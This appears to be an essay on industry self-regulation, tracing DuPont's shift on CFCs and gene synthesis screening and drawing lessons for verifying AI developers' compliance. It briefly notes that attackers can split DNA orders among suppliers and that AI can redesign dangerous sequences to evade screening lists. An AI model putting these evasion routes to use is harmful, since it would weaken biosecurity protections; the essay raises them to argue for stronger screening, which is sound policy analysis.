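Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronics. They destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. *There's money in the air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Unlike the chemical and drug companies, DuPont sold huge quantities of the product being limited.

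In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if they proved to be a threat to health, but for years it disputed that they were. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, in September 1987. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to American senators that the science did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", in a letter quoted in *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace critique. That month, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

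Glas, writing for DuPont in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, said the company's view had changed with the best available evidence. The timing fits that explanation, because in mid-March a NASA-led panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the Northern Hemisphere as well as Antarctica. But the hole over Antarctica had been public knowledge since 1985, so evidence alone doesn't explain why DuPont waited so long, or why it had backed an international limit before it accepted that deep cuts were necessary.

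Expected regulation explains more of DuPont's shift toward supporting limits on CFCs. If the United States had restricted CFCs on its own, foreign producers could have kept selling them, whereas a treaty put a similar burden on all producers. Until then, DuPont had lobbied as part of an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. Smith (1998) writes that other members felt betrayed when DuPont abandoned the group's position.

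Maxwell and Briscoe put most weight on profit, along with the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont was one of the few companies able to develop replacements. If, to use invented figures, it earned 5 cents on each dollar of CFC sales and could earn 20 cents on each dollar of a substitute, it could lose three quarters of its sales and still make the same profit. But few customers would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal and cheap, so DuPont needed the limit to create a market for substitutes.

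These explanations depend on each other because the scientific evidence made regulation likely, and regulation made the substitutes worth selling. Smith warns that DuPont gave different reasons to different audiences, which makes its actual strategy hard to establish. DuPont probably acted before its rivals because of profit, though the scientific evidence is probably why any of them had to act.

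The same treaty later provided a rough test, when governments proposed to ban methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone. Its producers and American farming companies fought the ban hard, and scientists disagreed about whether the alternatives would work. The ozone layer mattered as much as before, but this time nobody had an obviously profitable replacement. Even so, the treaty has succeeded overall. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits it with halting 99 per cent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

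### Gene synthesis companies

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. This saves biologists a great deal of work, but it could also help somebody build a virus. In 2009 several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen both orders and customers, under rules they wrote themselves before any law required it. They had little reason to resist screening, since dangerous orders are rare and one disaster could have ruined the whole industry.

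Screening still costs money. A company has to run software that compares each order with a list of known pathogens and toxins, pay experts to look at suspicious matches, and sometimes delay or refuse a sale. Suppose an order costs $90 to make and sells for $100, and screening adds $5. The company must either give up half its profit or raise its price and risk losing customers to a rival that doesn't screen. If every company has to screen, they can all charge $105 and few customers will have a reason to leave. Screening also becomes a larger part of the price as DNA gets cheaper to make. (These figures are made up.)

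This is a mild form of the collective action problem, and the most dangerous customers are the most likely to go elsewhere. If companies with 90 per cent of the market screen their orders, a determined attacker can look for a supplier in the other 10 per cent, so screening stops fewer than 90 per cent of such attackers. An attacker can also divide a sequence among several suppliers so that no single piece looks alarming.

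On 29 January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to make gene synthesis screening compulsory, with Senator Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor. The commerce secretary would require companies to screen orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, companies would also face audits, have to help detect divided orders, and risk fines of up to $750,000. Earlier federal rules relied mainly on conditions attached to research grants, so they missed buyers who used private money. In *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, AEI calls on the government to close this gap. The bill is not known to have become law.

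The Center for Health Security's *CHS commends senators' new bill to create federal biotech security framework* (2026) says that many leading American companies already follow such standards. A law would therefore add little to their costs and would mainly burden the rivals that undercut them. The companies' interest here largely coincides with the public's, so this is not a clear case of regulatory capture. The bigger weakness is technical. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it keeps its function but no longer resembles anything on the list. A company could then ship a dangerous sequence while obeying the law.

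### How far do these cases apply to AI?

AI developers are in a harder position than any of these companies. A limit on training could restrict their main product, they have nothing equivalent to sell instead, and outsiders may have trouble telling whether they comply.

| Industry | What the limit fell on | What companies could sell instead | How outsiders could detect a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
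| Chemical makers | Weapons they no longer made | Everything they already sold | Declared plants, records and chemical samples |
| Drug companies | Weapons they didn't make | Everything they already sold | Inspections, though a laboratory can clean up quickly |
| CFC producers | A large product line | Substitute chemicals | Production records and measurements of the air |
| Gene synthesis companies | A few dangerous orders | Nearly all other orders | Audits and test orders |
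| Frontier AI developers | Their next and best models | Older or restricted models | Chips and electricity use for large training runs; little for internal use |

DuPont could give up CFCs and still sell other products, such as nylon. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on AI models for their revenue, and a frontier model quickly loses value once a rival has a better one. Google, Microsoft and Meta are more like DuPont because they have other large businesses, but Meta is the developer that most firmly refuses a common limit, so having other products evidently isn't enough to make a company accept one.

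The limits that developers accept most easily, such as blocking dangerous biology requests, resemble gene synthesis screening. A pause in training is closer to the ban on methyl bromide, which companies fought because they had no good replacement.

In AI, the closest equivalent to a CFC substitute might be a safer way of building models. If one developer had a much better method of monitoring its models, a law requiring such monitoring would hurt its rivals and could make it money, as the CFC limits did for DuPont. Regulation could then gain a powerful supporter, but legislators might be tempted to write the rule around one company's method before anyone knew its faults. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce those too.

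AI's biggest disadvantage compared with chemicals is that violations are harder to detect. Inspectors at chemical plants look for specific molecules, and scientists can measure CFCs in the air without a company's permission. No similar test exists for a dangerous ability that a developer has not yet discovered in its own model. Developers can also use the same chips for a forbidden experiment one day and to answer customers' questions the next. In this respect AI is more like biology, where ordinary laboratories can do forbidden work and governments never agreed on inspections.

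Under the chemical treaty, an inspector can report only whether a forbidden substance is present. This offers a precedent for protecting AI developers' secrets by having evaluators publish only a verdict.

Staffing would be difficult in both fields. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the best-qualified chemical inspectors would come from industry and might later return to it with what they had learned. Some analysts wanted to bar them from private industry for five years. AI evaluators come from a small community where people often move between developers and research groups, so a five-year bar would protect secrets but might leave few people willing to do the job.

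AI also has no equivalent yet of the chemical treaty's trade penalties. A company can stay out of the White House Accord without losing customers, whereas the EU Code is at least backed by a law. The closest equivalent is Altman's proposal in July to deny frontier models and markets to countries and companies that broke common rules. It would put much less pressure on Chinese developers than the chemical penalties put on American exporters, because the United States already restricts Chinese developers' access to chips and they can build their own models.

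The chemical industry backed a ban in 1978, and the treaty took effect in 1997, which gave companies and governments 19 years to run trials, argue about samples and rewrite the rules. AI developers who think their own systems could become uncontrollable within a year or two can't wait that long, but they could do the easiest part now, which is a mock inspection. Anthropic could let METR run one with an engineer on the team whose only job was to steal secrets, as Monsanto did in Luling. Both sides would then know which secrets an inspection puts at risk and could stop arguing about the rest.
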